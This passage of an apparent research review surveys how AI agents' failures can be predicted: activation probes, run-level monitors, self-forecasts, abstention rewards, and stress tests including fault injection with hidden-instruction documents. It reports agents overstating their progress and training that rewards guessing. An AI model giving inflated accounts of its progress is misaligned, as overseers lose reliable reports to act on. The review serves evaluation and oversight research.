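| Trivia probe, moved to GSM8K (Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.50–0.60 |
| Neuron probe, moved to other subjects (*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*) | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Layer-by-layer entropy, moved to other benchmarks (*TriLens*) | 0.91 | 0.85 |
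| SAPLMA, an earlier probe, in the same test (*TriLens*) | 0.78 | 0.68 |

The reasoning probes performed better than chance on 587 of 600 pairs of tasks, so some of the signal that separates success from failure is shared across tasks. But that signal was weak. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.71 when both tasks required the same type of reasoning and 0.65 when they didn't. Transfer to or from arithmetic was the weakest.

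A probe can transfer well when the new task resembles the one it was trained on. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trained a small non-linear probe on GSM8K and applied it to olympiad problems, where it worked almost as well as a probe trained on those problems. The olympiad problems are much harder, but both sets are maths questions that need worked solutions. A change in the kind of task seems to reduce a probe's performance more than a change in difficulty does.

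A probe's performance also depends on the features it uses. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 sets of features under the same conditions. Raw activations and attention patterns, which record how much weight the model gives to earlier text, were hard to beat on familiar data. Their advantage narrowed on new datasets, where some compressed measures, such as the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens, kept more of their performance. More complex probes generally transferred worse, probably because they learned details of their training data. A developer who chooses a probe by its score on familiar data may therefore pick one that fails on new data.

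### Telling a hard task from a failing run

Papers on probes and other monitors for agents often report impressive results. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) used activations to predict whether agents would eventually fail at crafting games and online shopping tasks. For one crafting agent, the AUROC was 0.86 after the first round. For one shopping agent, it rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third, and for another it was near chance early on.

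Pooling easy and hard tasks can inflate such figures, just as pooling clean and noisy questions can. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give the example of two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that ignores the runs and scores every attempt by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts, but 0.5 within either task.

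Across large collections of agent runs, a predictor of this kind reached an AUROC of up to 0.945. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then compared successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model. Early in a run, the monitors they tested, including probes, scored only 0.50 to 0.55. The monitors did better later in the run and on weaker agents.

A monitor that mostly detects hard tasks can still help an operator decide which tasks to give an agent or which results to check first. It is much less helpful for deciding whether to stop a run in progress. In simulations with a fixed computing budget, stopping runs early helped only when the AUROC within a task reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. The signal has to be this strong because a false alarm that ends a good run wastes all the work done so far.

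### Reasoning length as a signal

Response length is easy to measure, even without access to a model's activations. In *Logical Phase Transitions*, Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy on logic problems fell from 94.66% for responses of 24 to 63 tokens to 39.77% for responses of 180 to 220 tokens. Accuracy was slightly higher for the longest responses, at 42.86%, but still not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

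A long response on these problems is a warning, but it mostly indicates that the problem is complex. Response length correlated with complexity at 0.65 when the correct answer was "true", 0.62 when it was "false", and 0.49 when it was "uncertain". In the "uncertain" group, some responses were very short even on complex problems. A model can write "uncertain" after hardly any work, so a short response does not show that a problem was easy.

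In the Apple puzzle study, by contrast, reasoning grew longer as puzzles became harder, then shrank near the collapse. Shojaee and colleagues found that this decline was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model can therefore produce the same amount of reasoning on a puzzle it usually solves as on one it never solves.

Suppose a model writes 6,000 tokens on easy puzzles, 15,000 on moderate ones and 6,000 on puzzles past the point where its accuracy collapses, with success rates of 95%, 60% and 0%. No single length threshold would separate its failures from its successes. An alarm for responses above 10,000 tokens would flag the moderate puzzles and miss all the hardest ones. An alarm for responses below 10,000 tokens would catch the hardest puzzles, but it would also flag all the easy ones and miss the failures on moderate ones.

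The text within a response can also contain warning signs. On the simplest Tower of Hanoi puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found a correct solution early, then wasted further reasoning on wrong ones. With five to seven disks, the solutions it considered became slightly more accurate as it continued. With eight or more, almost none were correct at any stage, so extra reasoning made no difference.

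Response length can also reflect how hard a problem is for people more than how hard it is for the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b wrote more on problems that human students had struggled with, even when the model could solve them reliably. The link between length and failure also depends on which runs are compared. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite an analysis of 9,374 coding runs in which failed runs were longer than successful ones by the same agent, but this relationship often reversed when different agents were compared on the same task.

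A better detector would compare a response with the length expected for that model and problem. This is possible for puzzles of known size. Writing out a solution to the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes roughly 10,000 tokens, so a list of moves half that long must be incomplete. For most real tasks, nobody knows the required length in advance, so a detector would first have to estimate the task's difficulty.

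## Whether models can predict their own failures

The easiest way to find out whether a task is too hard for a model is to ask the model. Unlike a probe, this requires no access to the model's activations, and it takes less compute than the repeated sampling needed to measure semantic entropy. The answer is usually a percentage, which researchers can compare with the model's actual performance.

A model's estimate of its own chance of success is more useful before or during a task than after it. If the estimate is low before the task, a person can do the job instead, and if it drops during the task, someone can stop the agent. Either step can prevent a failure, while a judgement made afterwards can only limit the damage. Timing matters less when an agent drafts a report, because nobody has relied on the draft when the agent finishes it.

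### Forecasts before a task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems. The prompt told the models not to solve the problem yet and warned that a later failure would have serious consequences. The models then attempted the problems separately. The researchers turned off extended reasoning because a model could otherwise have used it to solve the problem before giving its estimate.

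Every model overestimated its success rate, but most tended to give higher estimates to problems they could solve than to those they couldn't, so their AUROC was above 0.5. More capable models weren't generally better at predicting their own success. The Claude family was an exception. Its more capable models were less overconfident and seemed better at telling apart the problems they could and couldn't solve, but most Claude models were still worse at this than several Llama and GPT models.

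*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested agents that work by typing commands into a computer terminal. It compared GLM-5.2, a large open model, with two models small enough to run on a consumer device. Each model saw only a task's description and estimated its chance of success five times, then attempted the task up to 32 times. Each forecast in the table is the model's success rate plus its reported overconfidence.

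| Model | Forecast on TBLite | Success on TBLite | Forecast on TB2.1 (harder) | Success on TB2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |

The models' forecasts exceeded their success rates by 13 to 38 percentage points on TBLite, and by 2 or 3 points more on the harder TB2.1. The forecasts did respond to difficulty, falling nearly as much as the success rates between the two benchmarks. A user who subtracted 22 points from Tmax-9B's forecasts, based on its results on TBLite, would have overestimated its average success rate on TB2.1 by only about 2 points.

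Correcting the average doesn't help much with individual tasks. GLM-5.2's Brier score on TBLite was 0.21, where lower is better. Forecasting its average success rate of 73% for every task would have scored 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.20. Subtracting 13 points from each of its forecasts lowers its score by 0.13², to about 0.19, which is only slightly better than that constant forecast. The same correction gives the two small models scores of about 0.25 and 0.26, no better than a constant forecast. They may still rank tasks better than chance, which the Brier score doesn't measure separately. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

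### Nine contracts at a dollar each

Barkan and colleagues also tested how models use their forecasts. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A correct program earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. The model gave its estimated chance of success and its decision together, and all earlier contracts and results stayed in the conversation so it could learn from them.

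The experiment used 512 sequences, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks. Since half the tasks were solvable, accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn $4.50 per sequence. For most models, the tasks came from 271 problems that all the tested models had solved and 193 that all had failed. Telling these two groups apart is probably easier than judging tasks near the limit of one model's ability.

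GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. Other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved considerably, though Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Discrimination improved only slightly, so most of the extra profit came from accepting fewer contracts. All the models still predicted success more than half the time, even though they could complete only half of the tasks.

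The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates. For someone who cares only about average profit, a contract with success probability p is worth

expected profit = p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = 2p − 1 dollars

If a model wins $1 for succeeding at a task and loses $1 for failing, an estimated 80% chance of success gives it an expected gain of 60 cents, so it should accept the task. If its real chance is 30%, it loses 40 cents on average. The decision follows correctly from the estimate, but the estimate is wrong, so better reasoning about risk would not have prevented the loss.

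To test for rationality, Barkan and colleagues looked for a confidence cut-off above which each model accepted contracts. They allowed the cut-off to vary with the model's profit so far, and nearly all decisions fitted. At the cut-off p, a model with profit w should be indifferent between accepting and declining:

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Here u is the value the model places on each level of profit. Suppose the cut-off is 80% when profit is zero. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 gives u(−1) = −4, so losing a dollar counts four times as much as gaining one. All the models were risk averse in this sense. This explains how a small fall in confidence can greatly reduce the number of contracts accepted. At this cut-off, a model whose confidence drops from 82% to 77% rejects contracts it would have accepted.

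The researchers also checked that u rises with profit, as it should for a rational agent, but this check can't fail. Rearranging the equation gives

u(w + 1) − u(w) = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

Each step up in value is a positive multiple of the previous one, whatever the cut-off. The consistent cut-offs are better evidence, but a model that accepts almost everything will automatically fit some low cut-off.

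### Forecasts during a task

Barkan and colleagues ran ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs to fix. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls and estimated its chance of success after each one. The researchers expected these estimates to improve as the model worked and learned more about the task.

The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. For four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, judgements made after submission distinguished successes from failures significantly better than forecasts made after the first tool call. The Sonnet models' forecasts improved in this respect at first, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, but ended up worse than they started as confidence slowly rose on tasks they would fail. An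 operator who waited for late forecasts from these models would have had a weaker warning and less time to act on it. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found the opposite drift on 100 harder software tasks. They showed the unfinished work to a second copy of the same model at three points and asked it each time to estimate the chance of success.

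| Model | Success rate | Forecast at 25% of the run | Forecast at 50% | Forecast at 75% | AUROC at 25%, 50% and 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

Confidence fell by similar amounts in runs that succeeded and runs that failed. Halfway through, Claude's average forecast was only 10 points too high, yet its AUROC was close to chance. An operator who treated the falling forecasts as an alarm would have stopped runs that were going to succeed about as readily as runs that were going to fail.

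Several differences between the two experiments could explain the opposite drifts. In the first, models judged their own work as they continued it, whereas the second used a fresh copy whose prompt told it to look for signs of confusion. The experiments also used different models and tasks. In both experiments, a change in confidence was a poor guide to whether a particular run was going wrong.

Kaddour and colleagues also compared forecasts made before the work began with reviews of the finished code. The forecasts had slightly higher AUROCs for all three models (0.62 vs. 0.58, 0.53 vs. 0.51, and 0.64 vs. 0.55), but the differences were not statistically significant. Finished code that looks plausible may reassure the reviewer. In one task, the forecast gave a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewer saw a tidy patch and gave it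 82%, but the patch failed.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2 Codex, it lowered confidence in good and bad patches equally, so a simple statistical correction would have worked better. For the other two models, confidence fell more on bad patches, but this difference could be due to chance.

Forecasts made during a task are also weak for agents that search the web. *Last Step Matters* reports that every signal it tested still had an average AUROC below 0.70 when a run was 90% complete, and combining five signals didn't help. A late judgement is still useful for these agents, because an unsuccessful search usually does no harm and the agent can start again.

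Robots have less room for error because they may not be able to undo a spill or a breakage. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) tested eight models on simulated household tasks in which some actions failed without an error message and some completed steps came undone. As the tasks went on, the models predicted the final result more accurately but overestimated their current progress more. They often reported progress when nothing had changed and failed to notice setbacks. These mistakes made them more confident without good reason.

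### Judgements after a task

Rabanser and colleagues asked 15 models for their confidence after each task. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo, released in 2024, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, released in spring 2026. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches and work with files, and τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers. The researchers repeated each task and also tested the agents with reworded instructions, altered data formats and faulty tools.

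Calibration was noticeably better in recent models, especially Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. It remained low even on τ-bench. If confidence is informative, accuracy should rise when the researchers discard the least confident answers, but for most models it rose no more than if they had discarded answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

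The τ-bench results cover 26 of the original 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors. When a benchmark marks a correct result as wrong, an agent that was justifiably confident appears overconfident. Removing the faulty tasks improved measured calibration for almost every agent, so some of the overconfidence reported in published studies may come from incorrect answer keys.

Agents often failed on one run of a task they had solved on another, even though the researchers had removed deliberate randomness wherever the models allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied their order. Over two years of releases, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy.

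Most agents coped better with tool faults and altered data formats than with rewording, but the fault test may have been too mild to find a boundary. The test software selected 20% of tool calls for a fault, but its published code then retries each one up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The share of calls that return a fault to the agent is therefore

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

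An agent that makes 20 calls would encounter at least one such fault in about 35% of tasks. Near-perfect scores under these conditions don't show how agents behave when a fifth of tool replies are missing or wrong.

GAIA sorts its questions into three levels of difficulty. Consistency typically rose or fell steadily with difficulty, depending on the model. It was not usually lowest at medium difficulty, even though an agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails there. Robustness showed no clear relationship with difficulty. Calibration and discrimination were both modestly worse on harder questions, where agents failed most often, so confidence was least informative on those questions.

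### Calibrated on average, uninformative at the boundary

Rabanser and colleagues describe a coding agent that states about 70% confidence in every review it writes. Suppose such an agent attempts 100 tasks, half well within its competence and half near the limit.

| Tasks | Number | Successes | Success rate | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well inside the envelope | 50 | 48 | 96% | 70% |
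| Near the boundary | 50 | 22 | 44% | 70% |
| All | 100 | 70 | 70% | 70% |

The agent's expected calibration error is zero and its AUROC is 0.5, as for any constant forecast that matches the average success rate, but near the boundary it overstates its chances by 26 points. If it called a person whenever its confidence was below a set cut-off, it would never call at a cut-off of 60% and would always call at 80%.

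If the agent instead stated 96% on the first group and 44% on the second, its calibration error would still be zero, but its AUROC would be 0.81. Any cut-off between 44% and 96% would send the 50 harder tasks to a person and prevent 28 of the 30 failures.

Training a model to forecast better can run into the same problem. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small Qwen agent on a text game about household chores. The agent stated its confidence at every step and received a higher reward the closer that confidence was to the final result. Average calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward.

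Much of that gain came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Its Brier score improved from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but always answering 5.7% would have scored 0.054.

Discrimination also improved, though by less. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The agent became better at recognising from the start which tasks it would fail, but not detectably better at telling a successful attempt from a failing one at the same task. In a second game, this latter ability did show some early improvement. Such training therefore has the same limits as a monitor that mostly detects hard tasks.

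### Whether training rewards guessing

A model can act on a low forecast by abstaining, which means declining to answer or act because failure seems likely. Whether it learns to do this depends partly on how its trainers score a refusal. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ points. If the chance of being right is p, answering is worth p − λ(1 − p) on average, so a model should answer when

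p > λ ÷ (1 + λ)

If a correct answer earns 1 point and declining to answer earns 0, a model gains by answering only when its chance of being right is above 50% for a wrong-answer penalty of 1 point, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9. Many tests have no penalty, so even a guess with a 5% chance of success scores better on average than declining to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that both training and evaluation reward guessing in this way. They recommend changing how existing benchmarks score uncertainty, because adding a few special tests would leave the main leaderboards unchanged.

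The threshold describes an ideal model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a trained model may misjudge its chances or fail to learn the best policy. An experiment in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows how far a real model can depart from it. A small Qwen model could answer school maths problems or write "I don't know". Before training, it was right on 70.1% of the training problems it answered. If it treated all problems alike, answering and refusing would be equally good at a penalty of

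λ = 0.701 ÷ 0.299 = 2.34

With penalties below this level, the model kept answering nearly every problem. At a quarter of the level, it abstained on 1% of new problems in one run and 3% in another, compared with 2% before training. At four-fifths of the level, an ideal model would refuse any problem it had less than a 65% chance of solving, but this model abstained on only 3%. More than 3% of the problems almost certainly fell below that threshold, so the penalty hadn't taught the model to identify them.

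Even with a penalty 25% above the break-even level, the model still answered 94% of problems. Training also made it better at maths, and within 40 steps its accuracy passed the 75% needed to make answering worthwhile. These results come from one very small model, but they support the claim that a weak penalty doesn't stop a model from guessing.

Penalties can also make a model refuse too often. Common training methods sample several answers to a question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If every answer is "I don't know", all the scores are equal, so training no longer pushes the model to attempt an answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this kind of collapse and treats it as a caveat to the remedy Kalai and colleagues proposed. It favours rewarding both correct answers and accurate stated confidence, with more weight on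 correctness.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for abstaining and varied the size of the reward. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

### The cost of refusing

A model that refuses everything never gives a wrong answer, so a fall in errors means little without knowing how many of the refused tasks it could have done. *Abstain-R1* (2026) discourages needless refusals by deducting a point when a model answers "I don't know" to a solvable problem, while a wrong answer scores 0. For an unanswerable question, the model earns 0.3 points for abstaining and a full point if it also explains what is missing.

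This scheme discourages needless refusals, but it rewards guessing at the edge of competence. When a model has no idea how to solve a solvable problem, a wild guess scores better than admitting ignorance. If the model is certain to answer wrongly and can't explain what is missing, abstaining has an expected score of 0.3(1 − q) − q, where q is the chance that the problem is solvable. That score is positive only when q is below 23%. The scheme therefore teaches a model to recognise defective questions more than to recognise its own limits.

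The right balance between attempting and refusing tasks depends on how bad a failure is. The table shows the total scores of three models on the 100 tasks from the earlier example, where a success earns 1 point, a refusal 0 and a failure −λ. The models can do the same tasks but state different levels of confidence. Each attempts a task when its stated confidence is above λ ÷ (1 + λ).

| Stated confidence (easier tasks, harder tasks) | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 10 |
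|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate for each group (96%, 44%) | 55 | 46 | 42 | 28 |
| Accurate only on average (70%, 70%) | 55 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfident (98%, 80%) | 55 | 40 | −20 | 28 |

When the penalty for failure is small, all three models should attempt every task, and refusing the harder ones would lose 22 successes. At a penalty of 3, the model that forecasts 70% for every task refuses them all, including 48 well within its abilities that it would have completed. The overconfident model attempts everything and loses 20 points. It still ranks the tasks correctly, so a user with records of its past results could raise its cut-off from 75% to 90% and recover the full 42 points. No cut-off would help the model that always forecasts 70%.

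## Testing for the boundary before a system is used

A user can correct an overconfident model's forecasts with records of its past results, but a new system has none. Developers can create them before release by predicting success from a task's demands, searching for the point where failures begin, or stressing the whole system until something goes wrong.

### Predicting success from a task's demands

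A model that scores 80% on a maths test will fail about a fifth of similar questions, but the score doesn't show which ones. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which *Nature* published in 2026, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed a method for predicting which questions a model will fail. They wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and amount of work. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or above. A question about a child who looks for her marble in the wrong place, because she didn't see anyone move it, might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

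GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample. Fifteen models then answered the questions. For each model and scale, the researchers plotted success against demand. At each level, they included only questions that were no more demanding on any other scale. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. A model with an ability of 4 therefore fails about half of these questions at level 4, so it can't be safely relied on all the way up to that level.

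Comparing a model's abilities with a test's demands can explain results that otherwise look contradictory. A small version of DeepSeek-R1, with 14 billion weights, has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. Typical questions in GSM8K, the school maths set, have demands of 2 and 1 on the same scales, and the model gets 90.5% of them right. It gets 13.3% right on a set of olympiad problems with demands of around 4 and 5.

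Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model to predict its success on individual questions. Each program learned from the model's past results which combinations of demands lead to failure, so it can predict the result on a new question from the question's demand ratings, without running the model. They compared these programs with a language model trained to predict success from the question's text, and with a simpler program that used numerical summaries of the question's words. The table gives average AUROCs over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate models.

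| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word summaries | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Demand ratings have an advantage over a trained language model on new benchmarks, where word summaries are useless, but not on familiar tasks. Predictions from the ratings also stayed well calibrated on new benchmarks, with an average error of 0.04.

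The method worked less well for reasoning models. On new benchmarks, the AUROC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results for strong models partly to a shortage of very hard questions, which left few failures to learn from.

This shortage has become more serious as models have improved. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, analyses scores for 21 models and finds that the best now exceed level 5 on every group of scales. No question in the collection is rated above 5, so scores beyond that level come from extending the fitted curve. Zhou and colleagues fitted the curve with an artificial point at level 20, where they assumed zero success, and gave that point half the total weight. For the strongest models, the method therefore shows that the boundary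 lies beyond the hardest questions but gives little information about how far beyond.

The single-scale abilities can also mislead when a model is much stronger in one subject than another. Suppose a model has an ability of 6 in formal science but only 1 in natural science, and it fails a question that demands 4 in formal science and 3 in natural science. The model fell short in natural science, but the failure counts against its formal science ability and is left out of the calculation for natural science. The test is also limited to text questions, which the models answered without tools.

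### Predictions for agents

Agents add another difficulty, because success depends on the software around the model as well as the model. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, estimated the two contributions separately for coding agents:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(d − m − s))

Here m is the model's ability, s is the contribution of its harness and d is the task's difficulty. The chance of success is 50% if m + s equals d, and 88% if m + s exceeds d by 2.

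Ge and colleagues first estimated each task's difficulty, d, from the results of many agents, then trained a program to predict it from the task's description, code, tests and reference solution. On two benchmarks left out of training, the best AUROCs were 0.70 and 0.74. Using only each model's average success rate gave 0.57 and 0.64, while difficulties estimated from the agents' actual results gave 0.91 on both. The program therefore fails to predict most of what determines success on an unfamiliar benchmark. Someone with a new task for an agent will usually also lack a reference solution. On one familiar benchmark, using the problem description alone lowered the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.79.

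Pooling attempts from strong and weak agents can also inflate these figures, as mixing easy and hard tasks does. A predictor that scores each attempt only by the agent's overall strength can reach a high AUROC without separating the tasks a given agent will solve from those it will fail.

In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) measured the size of this effect across 5,230 tasks from 17 agent benchmarks. Treating all tasks as equally difficult gave an AUROC of 0.715. Giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty raised this to 0.806, though these averages couldn't rank two tasks from the same benchmark. They therefore measured how well predictions ranked tasks within a benchmark. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one, was 0.40 when the program had trained on other tasks from the same benchmarks and 0.23 when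 it had not.

Such predictions can help a developer choose which tasks to test first, but they are too weak to use in deciding whether an agent should attempt an important job of an unfamiliar kind. Each of Zhou and colleagues' scores covers a single model, so differences between models can't inflate it, but differences between easy and hard benchmarks still could.

### Searching between a success and a failure

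If an experimenter can adjust a task's difficulty, running the system is more reliable than predicting what it will do. Suppose an agent correctly reconciles a batch of 16 invoices but fails with 80. The experimenter can narrow down where failures begin by bisection, repeatedly testing the midpoint between the largest batch the agent got right and the smallest it got wrong.

| Test | Invoices | Result | Boundary now lies between |
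|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | success | 48 and 80 |
| 2 | 64 | failure | 48 and 64 |
| 3 | 56 | success | 56 and 64 |
| 4 | 60 | success | 60 and 64 |
| 5 | 62 | failure | 60 and 62 |
| 6 | 61 | failure | 60 and 61 |

Binary search can locate the boundary among 64 possible positions in six tests, and each further test doubles the number of positions it can cover. The method assumes that repeating a test would always give the same result. Suppose instead that the agent succeeds 90% of the time with up to 60 invoices and 10% of the time with more. The chance that all six tests point the search in the right direction is then 0.9⁶, or 53%. A single unlucky failure at 48 invoices would send the search towards smaller batches, and it would miss the boundary at 60.

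Running each size five times, with different invoices each time, and taking the majority result requires 30 runs and raises the chance of a correct search to about 95%.

Repetition helps less when performance declines gradually. Distinguishing a true success rate of 55% from one of 50% takes about 400 runs, the number at which the difference is twice the standard error. With a gradual decline, no single batch size marks the boundary, so it is more useful to fit a curve to all the results and report the sizes at which the agent succeeds 90%, 50% and 10% of the time.

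Bisection also finds only one crossing between success and failure. In the equation puzzles of Zheng and colleagues, errors peaked at an intermediate number of equations, so a search between a short list and the peak would miss the recovery on longer lists. Running a few widely spaced tests first can reveal such a pattern.

The nearest equivalent for agents on ordinary tasks is adaptive testing, which Ge and colleagues borrowed from school examinations. After each result, the program updates its estimate of the agent's ability and picks the task that should be most informative:

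information = p × (1 − p)

where p is the predicted chance of success. A task with a 50% chance scores 0.25 and one with a 99% chance scores 0.0099, so the first is about 25 times as informative. In simulations with 30 combinations of model and harness, the starting estimate alone was as accurate as one based on about ten randomly chosen tasks. By about 40 tasks, the advantage had disappeared. The result is one number for the agent's ability, which doesn't identify the kind of task that makes it fail.

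### Searching for pairs of similar inputs

A photograph or a road can vary in thousands of ways. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) describes DeepJanus, a program that searches these variations for pairs of similar inputs, one that the system handles correctly and one that it doesn't. A large and varied collection of these pairs traces the boundary.

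DeepJanus starts with an input that the system handles correctly, copies it and changes one copy slightly. It then repeatedly alters the pairs and keeps the best ones, much as a breeder selects animals. Two scores guide the selection:

quality = distance to the nearest stored pair − k × distance between the two inputs

closeness = score of first input × score of second input

The first score should be high and the second low. The first is higher for pairs that are unlike those already found but whose two members are alike, and the constant k sets the balance between these two criteria. For a system that reads handwritten digits, an input's score is the system's confidence in the correct digit minus its highest confidence in any other. If the system gives a picture of a 5 70% for "5" and 20% for "6", the picture scores 0.5. If it gives the altered copy 45% and 50%, the copy scores −0.05. The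 product of these two scores is negative, so the picture and its copy lie on opposite sides of the boundary.

Riccio and Tonella compared a classifier that was right on 99.1% of ordinary test images with a poorly trained one that was right on 84.3%. People who were shown 90 misread digits from the boundary of each classifier could read 82 of the weaker one's and 69 of the stronger one's. Even the classifier that made very few errors on ordinary images thus misread many digits near its boundary that people could read.

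In the second test, DeepJanus bent the road until a simulated car that steers by camera left its lane. For a car trained on varied roads, only 1 of the 142 failing roads met American guidelines for how sharply a road may curve, compared with 56 of 229 for a car trained on a single wavy road. Engineers can use this result to separate failures on roads the car might meet from failures on roads that curve too sharply to meet the guidelines.

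The search needs a way to generate realistic inputs, a measure of how similar two inputs are, and a score that shows when the system is getting closer to failure. It also needs many runs. The digit search altered 100 pairs in each of 4,000 rounds, or 400,000 in all, while the driving search needed about 1,200 runs. Ge and colleagues put the cost of running an agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500, or about 70 cents to a dollar per task. At that price, as many runs as the driving search used would cost roughly $1,000, and as many as the digit search used would cost at least $280,000.

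Language raises a further problem, since changing one word can change the correct answer. Choi and Kwon used this in their pairs of scenarios that differ by one fact, but they prepared the pairs in advance and did not search for where a model fails. An automated search would have to check that both versions have a known answer and run the model on each several times.

### Provoking small failures in the whole system

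Some failures appear only when the model, tools, memory and people work together. Companies that run large internet services therefore deliberately cause faults in their live services, a practice John Allspaw described in a 2012 article. Woods reports that such organisations accept small failures even during important periods of operation, because events at the edge will keep happening however well they plan. After each failure, staff review what happened without assigning blame and change how they run the service. They expect the next failure to be different, so they mainly practise general skills, such as recognising an anomaly and deciding which functions to protect.

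*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adapts this and older engineering methods to AI. It recommends testing a system under representative conditions first, then probing the boundaries where failures become more likely or more severe. An evaluator can run more tasks, corrupt the inputs or disturb the environment. For agents, the disturbances include damaged memory, documents with hidden instructions, and tools that crash, leave out part of a reply or return a wrong value. A crash usually produces an error message, but a wrong value can look like a normal reply, so an agent that handles crashes well may still accept false data.

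The evaluator raises the rate or severity of one fault at a time and records whether the agent finished. Pan and colleagues also want the evaluator to record whether the agent respected its permissions, used valid information, stopped when it should have and avoided side effects. A run counts as a failure if the agent reaches a correct result after taking an unauthorised action, and may count as a success if the agent detects that it lacks information it needs and asks a person.

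Fault injection produces performance curves for the whole system, along with a record of how quickly anyone noticed each fault and whether the system recovered. The results can depend heavily on details outside the model. In 2026 experiments cited by Pan and colleagues, Tan and colleagues injected faults into the web traffic around agents and found that reliability depended on the surrounding software as well as the model. The faults have to be severe enough to push the system to a limit, and the mild ones used by Rabanser and colleagues may not have been.

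Faults also need testing in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Five kinds of fault at four levels each give 4⁵, or 1,024, settings, and testing each setting ten times would take 10,240 runs. Pan and colleagues suggest statistical designs that spread a smaller number of tests evenly over the possibilities. This makes the testing feasible, but it can miss a narrow region of failure between the chosen settings.

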